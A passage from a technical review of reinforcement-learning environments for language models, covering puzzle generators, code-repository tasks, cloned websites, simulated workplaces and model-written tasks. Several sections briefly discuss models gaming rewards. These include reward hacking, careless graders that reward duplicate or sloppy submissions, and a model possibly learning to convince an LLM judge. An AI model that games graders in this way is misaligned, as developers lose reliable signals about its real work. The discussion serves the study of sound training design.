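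The Reasoning Gym result fits this pattern, with a large gain for Qwen on MATH and almost none for Llama. But the Qwen model was an Instruct version, and these seem to respond less to faulty rewards. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained only marginally. Random rewards might therefore have produced much less than the 9.7-point gain. Stojanovski and colleagues do not report training the same model on the same puzzles with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from solving puzzles correctly.

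Some better evidence comes from outside the Qwen family. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments. The synthetic problems produced better results on mathematics tests.

### Why the number of environments matters

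To test the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues built four training collections from RLVE-Gym, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest had only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a number game, the third had 16 environments, including shortest paths and Hamiltonian paths, and the largest had 256. They trained the four models from their difficulty experiment on each collection and tested them on the same 50 held-out environments, using problems from the five lowest difficulty levels. All four models did better with each increase in the number of training environments.

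All four are Qwen models or descendants of one, but that matters less when comparing one environment with 256. A model that improves under almost any reward should improve as much with one as with 256, so this effect can't easily explain the difference.

The model trained on a single environment also had plenty of new problems. Each training step used 128 tasks, so 400 steps gave it 51,200 multiplication problems, while the model trained on the largest collection got about 200 problems from each environment. The mix helped more because the later multiplication problems mostly repeated a procedure the model had already practised.

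Varied training tasks also reinforce narrow shortcuts less often. If a model finds a shortcut that works only for multiplication, every task in the smallest collection reinforces it, but only one task in 256 does in the largest. Zeng and colleagues note that variety matters in supervised fine-tuning too, where adding new kinds of task helps more than adding examples.

Some of the improvement may also arise because a larger collection is more likely to include something very similar to a test task. The held-out environments included a skyscraper puzzle, a problem about sorting with two stacks and a version of Countdown. The collection of 256 had another skyscraper puzzle, a problem about sorting with one stack and another version of Countdown, none of which was in the collection of 16. Holding out whole families of puzzles would show how much of the improvement depends on such similarities.

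Adding environments may also help less as their number grows. *Agent-World* (2026) trained a model to use software tools, and the model's average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000. Most of the gain came from the first 500.

### From puzzles to ordinary benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 H100 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and instruction following. Roughly 1,100 more GPU-hours on the puzzles raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours of the original training raised it by only 0.49.

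The benchmarks were two years of the AIME, two other sets of mathematics problems, a programming test and a set of hard reasoning problems, so the gains carried well beyond RLVE-Gym. But the comparison favors the puzzles, because the other run kept using problems the model had largely exhausted. Any good new material might have done better than those old problems.

A second experiment is fairer. Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to reason by imitation but had had no reinforcement learning. They trained one copy on their puzzles and another on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, with an otherwise identical setup. The copy trained on puzzles scored about two points higher on average. Its lead on programming and general reasoning is unsurprising, since DeepMath contains only mathematics, but it also scored higher on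 two of the mathematics benchmarks and about the same on the AIME. Building DeepMath cost around $138,000 and took around 127,000 hours of processor time.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also found transfer to hard mathematics in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with no mathematics problems in either stage. The share of OlymMATH-Hard problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. That increase covers both stages, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

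### Where practice does not carry over

Training on a single kind of puzzle often helps with that puzzle and nothing else. Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleCraft*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on three puzzles made from photographs. In Jigsaw the model puts shuffled tiles back in place, in PatchFit it picks the piece missing from a picture, and in Rotation it works out how far someone has turned the picture. These are the scores on 1,000 new images:

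| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 |
| Jigsaw only | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
| PatchFit only | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
| Rotation only | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 |
| All three | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 |

Training on one puzzle never raised the score on either of the others by more than half a point, and training on Jigsaw cut the Rotation score by 19 points. The mixed run did well on all three. It beat the run trained only on Rotation at that puzzle, using 10,000 rotation puzzles where the other used nearly 83,000, which is more evidence that variety can matter more than quantity.

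The same models did improve on general image tests. The Jigsaw model averaged 67.8% over nine benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the untrained model. But the models had to write out their reasoning on those tests, which lowers the untrained model's scores. On six of the benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 72.9% with written reasoning and 74.9% when it answered directly, while the Jigsaw model averaged 75.7% and 75.2%. So most of the Jigsaw model's advantage comes from no longer losing points when it writes out its reasoning.

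The study by Li and colleagues covers mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and its results are mixed. Knights-and-knaves training raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 56.4% to 68.4%. It also raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 30. The Instruct model's score rose from 10% to 99% on knights and knaves but fell from 31.5% to 17.9% on ZebraLogicBench, another test of logic puzzles.

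The effect on programming depended on the mix of training data. The base model averaged 67.5% on two tests of short programs. Training on knights and knaves puzzles alone lowered that to 56.1%, but training on them together with a second set of logic puzzles raised it to 71.4%. Mathematics alone left the model 3.2 points below the base score, and mathematics combined with puzzles left it 22.6 points below. Li and colleagues suggest that programming differs too much in structure from mathematics and puzzles. Training on all three subjects gave the best overall average, 56.6%, but a lower puzzle score than training on puzzles alone.

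Some of these losses may have little to do with programming ability. Training on one set of mathematics problems raised the base model's score on HumanEval from 70% to 82% but lowered its score on MBPP from 65% to 39%. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so a loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. A change in how the model formats its answers would explain the difference better.

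### When a learned strategy collapses

A model can also learn a good method and then stop using it when the problems change. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it to find inputs that produce a given output. One such function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, and the last digit with its difference from the first. For example, the inputs 20 and 31 both produce 22.

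There are two main ways to solve these puzzles. The model can work backwards through the code and calculate most of the digits (derivation), or it can guess whole strings and check each one (enumeration). Pang and Wang used another language model to label the answers by method, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 samples.

During training, the outputs had four to six digits and the model had to find two inputs for each. On new functions under the same conditions, it got about 91% right and used derivation 85% of the time. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when it had to find three to six inputs. The test that differed most from training used functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input, and accuracy there fell to 6% and derivation to 48%. In most failures on the harder tests, the model kept guessing until it ran out of space.

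The model seems to have chosen a method too early. A simple classifier could predict better than chance which method the model would use, based on its internal activity just before it began reasoning. The model had learned the intended method and used it correctly in training, so this was not reward hacking.

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training tasks with functions for which every output has exactly one input, although the tests require several inputs. Accuracy under the training conditions stayed about the same. Under the largest shift, the use of derivation rose from 48% to 92% and accuracy rose from 6% to 25%. Averaged over three runs with different random seeds, accuracy under that shift rose from 5% to 22%. The change almost completely restored the use of derivation, but the model still got most of the answers wrong, often because of arithmetic mistakes.

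It probably helped because guessing succeeds less often when there is only one answer. In the example above, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings give the output 22, so about one guess in six is right. If a function reverses the string and adds 1 to each digit, only one string in 100 works. Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups of attempts, GRPO on average credits each step in proportion to how much it raises the chance of eventual success. Working out a digit from the code raises that chance a lot, while ruling out one wrong guess barely changes it. This gap is wider when guesses seldom succeed, so training then favours derivation more strongly.

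This result complicates the case for adding environments. Pang and Wang also doubled the number of functions from 18 to 36, but guessing still worked on the new ones, and accuracy under the shifts did not improve. Adding a task that rewarded a better method did help, though nobody would have found that task by looking for the ones most similar to the test. With three one-answer tasks for every original task, the model used derivation most often but made more mistakes in carrying it out, and it was less accurate than with an even mixture.

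### Generated problems as examples to imitate

A generator that produces each problem with its answer can also supply examples for supervised fine-tuning. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) wrote 50 generators for this purpose, covering logic, planning, mathematics and code among other subjects. They trained SmolLM3-3B-Base on a mixture of web text and instructions. In some runs they replaced 20% of the mixture with generated problems and answers, keeping the total amount of training the same.

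Training on the researchers' own problems raised the score on DROP, which tests reading and simple arithmetic, from 33.1 to 41.7. Scores on three other reasoning tests rose by between 0.6 and 1.7 points. Training on Reasoning Gym's problems raised the DROP score to 39.2 but lowered the score on one of the other tests, a set of algorithmic problems, from 43.6 to 40.7. All scores are averages over five runs. The results show that generated puzzles can provide part of their benefit without reinforcement learning, which requires many attempts at each problem.

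For some tasks, including finding a path through a network, Sileo and colleagues also trained the model to imitate every step of a correct algorithm. This consistently worked worse than showing it only the answer, even with the same amount of training.

Sileo and colleagues also trained small models on one Reasoning Gym task at a time. Tasks that a model partly learned tended to transfer best. Tasks it hardly learned were generally of little use, and tasks it mastered completely were no better than partly learned ones. Grid and board puzzles did poorly, and Sudoku remained weak even after adjusting for its length. The best tasks for one model were not always the best for another. The task rankings for two models from the same family matched on 88% of pairs of tasks, but the ranking for a model from a different family matched theirs on only 70 to 72%, where chance would give 50%.

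### Small models and puzzle-like tests

The models that learned from puzzles in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and many had 3 billion or fewer. Larger models could gain less because they already have the habits that puzzles teach, or gain more because they can learn from harder puzzles. Results also depended heavily on the starting model in Pang and Wang's trials. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 27% on their task after training, while the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 steps. They chose Qwen2.5-7B because it fell between the two, so the collapse they found may not appear in a stronger model on the same problems.

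The tests also resemble the training. Like a puzzle, an AIME question states everything the solver needs and has one short answer that a program can check. A model that has learned to work through cases, check its result and present it correctly should do well on both. Even the programming tests ask for short programs that other programs can run. Sileo and colleagues say that their results do not establish any improvement on open-ended work or on tasks that require a model to act in the real world, and neither do the results of the other puzzle experiments. None of the experiments tested whether practising on puzzles makes a model better at interpreting vague requests, finding information that is missing from the prompt, or recovering from a mistake made an hour earlier.

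## Simulated software, websites and workplaces

Most office and software work, unlike a puzzle, requires a model to act on something, such as a program's files, a shop's website or a company's records. To practise this work, the model has to restart from the same point thousands of times, which real websites and companies do not allow.

### The parts of the environment

An environment that simulates software, a website or a workplace starts from a saved copy of files and data. The model can act by typing commands, using a mouse and keyboard, or calling named functions such as "send message". After each action it receives the output of a command or a screenshot, until it stops or runs out of steps.

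The grader usually looks only at the outcome. If s₀ is the starting state, s_T the state after the last action and m the model's final message, then

reward = g(s₀, s_T, m)

where g is the grading rule. For a question such as "which is the cheapest room?", the message matters. For a request to book the room, the final state matters. The formula leaves out the steps in between, so the model can find its own route, but a reckless route that happens to end well scores as much as a sensible one.

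Resets are essential because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If 16 attempts shared one hotel database, the first to book the last room would make the other 15 fail. Each attempt therefore gets its own copy, usually in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. *WebHarbor* (2026), which describes a collection of 153 cloned websites, reports an average reset time of about seven seconds. Local copies also respond faster than live websites. In *Weblica* (2026), Kar, Bachmann and colleagues cut the wait after each action from about 1.5 seconds to between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, which made training 30 to 40% faster overall.

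### Code repositories

A repository holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. On GitHub, the largest host of repositories, users report bugs as "issues", and developers propose fixes as "pull requests", which often include new tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this record into tasks. The model gets an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

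Suppose a calendar program crashed on 29 February, and the developer who fixed it added a test that enters that date. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it is a fail-to-pass test. Older tests, such as one confirming that the program rejects 31 April, pass before and after the fix, so they are pass-to-pass tests. The model succeeds only if every test of both kinds passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix therefore counts the same as no fix. The fail-to-pass test prevents the model from succeeding by changing nothing, and the pass-to-pass tests prevent it from succeeding by making the program accept every date, including 31 April.

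Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the tests, installed without errors and had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks. A typical task also has 51 tests of existing functions. The best model they tried in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

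SWE-bench was built for testing models, and its tasks were slow to produce because each old version of a project needs its own set of supporting software. Three later collections provide tasks for training:

| Collection | Tasks | Origin of the bugs | Successful attempts used in training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Issues that developers fixed | 491 | 20.6% |
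| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | Changes in the project history | 3,321 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Bugs planted in working code | 5,016 | 40.2% |

The scores are on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people selected for clear instructions and reliable grading. They are for versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved about 7% of these tasks before training.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, applied the SWE-bench method to other projects. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects, but setting up the software was so laborious that they made only 2,438 tasks runnable, from 11 projects. This took about 200 hours of human work, or about five minutes per runnable task.

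For *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built tasks from commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history, without using issues or pull requests. They had a language model write the missing tests and bug reports, and showed it the failing tests to keep the reports specific. In a comparison using 400 training attempts from each source, a model scored 27.8% after training with synthetic reports and 28.0% with human-written ones.

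In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created tasks by adding bugs to working programs. They asked a language model to introduce errors or rewrite functions from their descriptions, altered code by fixed rules (removing a loop, for instance), undid old pull requests, and combined several bugs into one task. About half of the changes made a passing test fail, and they kept only those. Because all the tasks for one project share the same installed software, they could make 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

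The table does not show that more tasks make a better model, because the three teams used different numbers of attempts from different stronger models. With about 500 attempts each, SWE-smith beat SWE-Gym by roughly eight points but R2E-Gym by less than one. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that SWE-smith, with twenty times as many tasks, did slightly worse than SWE-Gym under the same training procedure. The same paper reports that training on tasks from real projects raised a newer model's score from 22% to 64%.

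The results in the table also come from imitation. Each team trained a weaker model to copy successful attempts by a stronger one, such as Claude, and used the tests only to select those attempts. Larger developers also use such tasks for reinforcement learning. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories and used the method on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a February 2026 statement by OpenAI that the benchmark no longer measured frontier coding ability.

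All these collections check that a task's tests fail on the broken code and pass on the reference fix. This shows only that the tests distinguish those two versions. They might still accept a faulty fix, or reject a correct one that differs from the reference. The SWE-Universe team found some tests that did not match the instructions. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also warns that a builder who looks only at a command's exit code or a superficial log may approve an environment in which the intended tests never ran.

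### Clones of websites and desktop programs

Real websites are difficult to use for training because they change and block automated visitors. In *WebHarbor*'s trials, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on more than 100 live sites. In WebVoyager, a similar test on 15 sites, 22% of the tasks were out of date because the sites had changed. Developers also cannot let a half-trained model use real accounts, where its purchases and messages would take effect.

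A model can observe a website in two main ways, as text or as a screenshot. The text lists the page's structure, with entries such as "button 42: Submit", so that the model can answer "click 42". This takes little computation and makes misclicks unlikely, but the code of real websites is often irregular or poorly labelled. On a screenshot, the model has to name a point, such as 482 pixels across and 314 down. Screenshots also work for desktop programs that expose no page structure. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, give their model the three latest screenshots, a shortened web address and a record of its earlier thoughts and actions. More screenshots would take up more of the model's limited input, and three gave the best balance.

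WebArena, released in 2023, was the early template for such environments. It has five sites that researchers can run on their own computers: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a map. It has 812 tasks (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*), and programs check the results. Five sites are enough for a test, but a model trained only on them could learn those particular sites rather than how to use websites in general. A later collection, REAL, copied 11 commercial sites, though the model starts already logged in.

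Newer collections are much larger because language models now write most of the code. Chae and colleagues made clones of 149 sites. The *WebHarbor* clones took 57 volunteers five months, and their 3,518 tasks include 1,117 that require logging in. The volunteers listed what each task needed, such as a search page, a set of products and a working checkout, and had coding models build only those parts instead of copying whole sites. Awadallah and colleagues built only six clones, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, but filled each with detailed, consistent data.

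Kar and colleagues compared two cheaper methods. One records everything a real site sends to the browser and plays it back later. The software strips out the times and session codes that requests often contain, because they would stop a request from matching the recording. A recording looks exactly like the original but holds only what the site sent that day. The other method has a language model invent a site, such as one for a yoga studio, with working forms and menus. After the same preliminary training, a model trained with reinforcement learning on invented sites scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 35.3% for one trained on recordings. It also scored higher on a second live test, by 33.5% to 30.2%, but slightly lower on a shopping test. Training therefore does not require an exact visual copy, although the two sets of tasks differed in other ways.

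Developers don't need to imitate desktop software if they can run the actual program in a container. They only need to invent the files and accounts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes tools from a company called HUD that package a browser, game or spreadsheet this way. A second program in the container translates the model's "click" and "type" commands into actions and returns the result. When a product runs only on its owner's servers, as Slack and Salesforce do, companies build a clone, which can cost from $20,000 to several hundred thousand dollars.

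### Workplaces made of tools, messages and users

Instead of a screen, a workplace environment can give the model functions such as "find order", "issue refund" and "send message", which read and change a simulated database. One call replaces several clicks, so attempts are shorter and fewer fail because the model misses a button. The approach suits software that offers the same functions to real users. One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that some business systems don't offer such functions, so the model has to work through the screen.

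The simulated data have to agree with one another. Awadallah and colleagues filled their email clone with the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, including project discussions, regular contacts and matching calendar invitations. If a meeting were on Tuesday in an email but on Wednesday in the calendar, a question about it might have no right answer. Developers can also combine several tools in one environment. Kourabi and Patel give the example of a programming task with a code editor, a browser and Slack, where a message asking for a change to the feature arrives halfway through.

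Simulated users can supply information that is missing from the instruction, a feature that puzzles lack. Awadallah and colleagues built a system in which a second language model plays the user, answers questions and sometimes adds a request when the first is done. They sort tasks into eight cases, according to whether the user has given each of three things: permission for an irreversible step, all the details of the task, and the necessary personal information. If the instruction is only "book me a flight", the model should ask for the dates and passenger details, fill in the form, and ask again before paying. If the user has given all three, it should book without stopping to ask.

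The database cannot show whether the model asked permission before booking, because the record looks the same either way, so a separate grader has to examine the steps. Simulated users also add noise, since two attempts at the same task may receive different replies, and one may score higher because its user was more helpful.

### A worked example: an expense report

Suppose the environment is a clone of a company's expenses system. The instruction comes from an employee, Dana Ruiz: "File my expenses for the Berlin trip on 3 and 4 March. Charge them to project P-204 and submit the report to my manager." The database starts like this:

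| Table | Records |
|---|---|
| Employees | No. 17, Dana Ruiz, whose manager is no. 9, Omar Haddad |
| Receipts | R1: Berlin hotel, 4 March, €180. R2: train to Berlin, 3 March, €95. R3: Munich restaurant, 11 March, €42 |
| Reports | No. 501: Dana's February trip, €210, approved |
| Report lines | One line for €210, in report 501 |

One correct sequence of actions is:

1. Open the receipts page and read all three receipts. The database does not change.
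2. Open Dana's profile to see who the manager is. Again nothing changes.
3. Create a report and choose project P-204. The system adds report 502 with the status "draft".
4. Add a hotel line for €180 and attach R1. The system adds a line to report 502.
5. Add a travel line for €95 and attach R2. The system adds a second line, and the total becomes €275.
6. Choose Omar Haddad as approver and press Submit. The status changes to "submitted".
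7. Tell Dana that the report is with Omar, and stop.

The grader compares the database before and after. It gives a reward of 1 if all of these conditions hold, and 0 otherwise:

- There is exactly one new report. It belongs to employee 17, names project P-204 and approver 9, and has the status "submitted".
- That report has exactly two lines, one for €180 with receipt R1 and one for €95 with receipt R2.
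- Nothing else in the four tables has changed.

The comparison ignores the report's number and submission time, which can differ between correct attempts. It also ignores the order of the lines and the wording of the title, because the instruction didn't specify them.

A careless builder might check only that Dana has submitted a report for €275. This check would accept a report with a single line for €275, only the hotel receipt attached and no project, which the accounts department would have to send back. It would also accept two identical reports, which the model could submit if the page was slow and it started again, and the company might then pay Dana twice.

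A model can make such mistakes without trying to cheat, but the training would still reinforce them. Suppose that two attempts in a group of eight are correct and a third files the report twice. Under the full condition, GRPO gives the third attempt an advantage of −0.58. Under the careless condition, all three count as successes, and the third attempt gets +1.29, the same as the two correct ones.

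Awadallah and colleagues use a similar before-and-after comparison. Their software lists every database row that changed, and a language model judges whether the list matches the intended change "and nothing else". Developers then don't have to write an exact condition for every task, and the judge can allow for harmless differences, but it can also make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

### What a simpler copy leaves out

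Fidelity is how closely a clone matches the real product, both in what the model observes and in how the software responds. A clone that looks right may still behave wrongly. In a pilot study of 26 clones for *WebHarbor*, reviewers found visual faults, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, in 13 clones and broken or shallow functions in 14. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many clones on the market are hastily generated, buggy and useless for training.

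Four graduate students checked a sample from the collection by Chae and colleagues. Navigation and forms always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time, and the graders gave the right verdict on 76% of tasks. The sample had only about 30 tasks, so the 76% figure could easily be off by ten points or more. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was a faulty reset that filled the site with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched what the model could find.

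Leaving data or features out of a simulated system usually makes its tasks easier. If the expenses system held only the two Berlin receipts, the model could attach everything it found and never learn to leave out the Munich dinner. For this reason, *WebHarbor* adds products that almost fit the request. A real expenses system might also convert currencies, reject hotels above a price limit or log the user out halfway through, and a model trained on a clone without these features gets no practice with them.

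Nearly all clones share some omissions. *WebHarbor* replaces live maps and constantly updating figures with static versions, and Awadallah and colleagues mention missing advertisements, delays and differences in layout. Most clones also never change, so *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of the same site to make models cope with redesigns.

Four models scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on *WebHarbor*'s copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live sites. *WebHarbor* attributes the gap to the copies never blocking the model and having no outdated tasks, but simpler pages could also raise scores. The models ranked in the same order on both, which is encouraging, though the orders would match by chance one time in 24.

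Accuracy also matters for training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared a full method using verified synthetic sites with ordinary reinforcement learning on unchecked ones. The full method led to scores 6.2 to 16.5 points higher on three outside tests. Those tests are also simulations, and the gains were largest on the two most similar to the training sites.

### Results on the real sites

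The most direct test of a cloned website is whether training on it improves a model's performance on the original. Awadallah and colleagues cloned Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, and used a stronger model to generate successful attempts at tasks on the clones. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on these attempts completed 83.4% of tasks on the four live sites, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. The gain is substantial, but the first model also had more training data, and both learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

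Chae and colleagues trained two small models on the models' own successful attempts in 97 cloned websites, then tested them on sites outside that set. On 220 live tasks from Online-Mind2Web, Qwen3-4B rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and Llama-3.2-3B from 11.4% to 24.6%. Training on an existing collection of recorded attempts raised Llama's score almost as much, to 24.1%, but lowered Qwen's. Kar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and its average on three live tests rose from 24.8% to 35.6%. The imitation stage used attempts on real websites, so the clones account for only part of that gain.

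*WebHarbor* has the closest comparison between clones and live sites. It took a 4-billion-parameter model that another team had already trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on live sites. Starting from the version before reinforcement learning, it repeated that stage in clones, with the same method and a similar number of tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

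| Test | Grader | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on live sites | Trained in clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | Model | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | Model | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| New tasks in clones | Model | 35.5 | 25.7 | 41.5 |
| New tasks in clones | Program | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |
| WebArena | Program | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebArena, without automatic login | Program | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |

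Training in clones beat training on live sites in every row. But on the live tests, the scores for the other two versions come from the other team's paper, so changes in the sites or testing conditions may explain some of the difference.

The gain over the starting model also depends heavily on the grader. It is more than 20 points on the live tests, where language models judged the results, and between 0.9 and 4.9 points where programs checked them. On the new tasks in clones, the same model gained 6.0 points when a language model graded the results and 0.9 points, or about three of the 306 tasks, when programs did.

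During training, a language model, GPT-4.1, set the reward by judging the final answer, even though the clones would have allowed a check of the database. The model being trained may have become better at convincing such a judge. The programs may also have rejected valid solutions, which *WebHarbor* acknowledges as a risk. Chae and colleagues used programs to select their training attempts, and their two models gained 6.1 and 9.7 points on a smaller version of WebArena, which programs also grade.

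Live tests provide little evidence about the work that most needs a clone. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three versions of the *WebHarbor* model, 128 only required finding information. In their live tests, Awadallah and colleagues told their model to stop at the point where it would need a user's approval, since no real user was there to give it. These teams measured logging in, paying and changing records mainly in other simulations, and none of them tested a model on a company's actual expenses or customer system.

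## Environments written by models

Most of these methods depend on a lot of human work, from hand-written puzzle generators to websites cloned by volunteers. If a language model could write the task, the software and the checker, the number of environments would depend mainly on computing power. The generated environments would still need to be checked for quality, and in most systems of this kind a language model does that too.

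### From a keyword to an environment

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, automated nearly the whole process for text puzzles. They used one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, at every stage:

1. The model reads one problem from each part of two reasoning tests and suggests topics, such as "time scheduling". The researchers add topics about algorithms, for a total of about 100.
2. For each topic, the model invents eight tasks and writes a program for each. The program draws random problems at a chosen difficulty, turns them into questions and checks the answers.
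3. The model reviews the code. The checker must work without a stored answer, or the problem must be easy for a program and hard to solve by hand. The model also looks for missing information and loopholes in sample questions. If an environment fails, the model revises it, then discards it if it fails again.
4. The model attempts problems at five difficulty levels. An environment stays only if the pass rate clearly falls as the level rises, which removes most tasks that are trivial or impossible.

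Of roughly 800 environments, 418 were kept. In one of them, the model is given a grid of random digits and must find the route from the top left corner to the bottom right whose digits have the smallest sum, moving only right or down. The checker computes the smallest sum with a standard algorithm and compares it with the model's answer.

He and colleagues drew 16,000 problems from the survivors and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps. These are the percentages of correct answers:

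| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The first gain, on BIG-Bench Hard, is less impressive than it looks because that test was one of the two that supplied the training topics. The model therefore trained on similar subjects, though with new problems. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model scored 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%, a lead of 2.8 points instead of 9.3. On the harder version, always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%. The mathematics gains are better evidence of transfer, although Qwen2.5 models sometimes improve in mathematics for other reasons.

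He and colleagues also compared three sources of reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model reached 75.2% when model-written checkers supplied the reward, 74.9% when model-written programs computed the reference answers, and 68.8% when Claude worked out the reference answers in text. Claude's code was apparently more reliable than its written reasoning. On the harder version of the benchmark, the three scores were within half a point of each other.

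Another test varied the number of environments while holding the number of problems at about 16,000. The model scored 75.2% with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. Variety seems to help, but the model did better with 25 environments than with 100, so which environments were randomly selected probably mattered too.

### Databases and tools

DeepSeek-AI used a similar process for environments in which a model acts, described in its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A language model with access to tools starts from a category such as trip planning, collects data from the web and stores them in a database. It writes functions for using the data, such as one that lists the hotels in a city. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a checker. The solution can use only those functions and ordinary calculation, so it can't read the database directly. If the checker rejects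 the solution, the model revises the solution or the checker until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou, and checking whether a plan meets the requirements is much easier than finding one that does. The trip must never repeat a city, hotel or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the afternoon's attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels.

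DeepSeek-AI kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, about 5% of all the agent tasks in the report. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that had written them solved 12% on the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

To test transfer, DeepSeek-AI took a version of the model that had learned only by imitation and trained it with reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tests of tool use whose environments and tools were not part of the training. A version trained with reinforcement learning only on code and search did no better than the imitation version. This is good evidence that models can learn something from model-written environments that they do not learn from code and search tasks. However, the synthetic tasks are also more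 similar to the tests, since both require the model to call unfamiliar functions in the right order.

### When the task and the checker share a mistake

DeepSeek's system accepts a task when the solution passes the checker. This would be strong evidence that both are correct if their errors were independent. Suppose each is wrong one time in ten. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so at most about 1.2% of the pairs that agree are wrong. But if both errors always come from the same misunderstanding, the solution and checker are wrong together in 10% of cases and still agree, so the check removes none of the wrong pairs.

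For example, the database for a two-person trip might list hotel prices per person. If the model that writes the task reads them as per room, its solution and its checker will both count half the true hotel cost. A model trained on the task that reads the prices correctly may then reject a plan that the checker accepts, or find no plan at all, and training will push it towards the wrong reading.

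Trial attempts catch only some of these mistakes. One success in 100 attempts shows that the checker accepts something, but a checker that accepts too much would also meet that requirement. ReSyn's difficulty test would remove a checker that accepts everything, because the pass rate would not fall at higher difficulty levels. The test could still keep a checker that consistently applies a wrong rule. The review stage also offers limited protection, because the same model writes and reviews the code.

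Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading models of 2025 build their puzzle environments. The models had difficulty writing unambiguous instructions, generators that reliably and quickly produced valid, varied problems, and checkers that handled the many forms answers take. They also often failed to design tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, which usually takes expert knowledge. These trials were preliminary, and the paper gives no failure rates.

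*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports that, before any checking, only 48.6% of tasks on websites written by models could be completed within the step limit. Fixed rules caught simple structural errors but missed faults that blocked the task, and a single review by a language model still left many of those faults.

### What a human audit can miss

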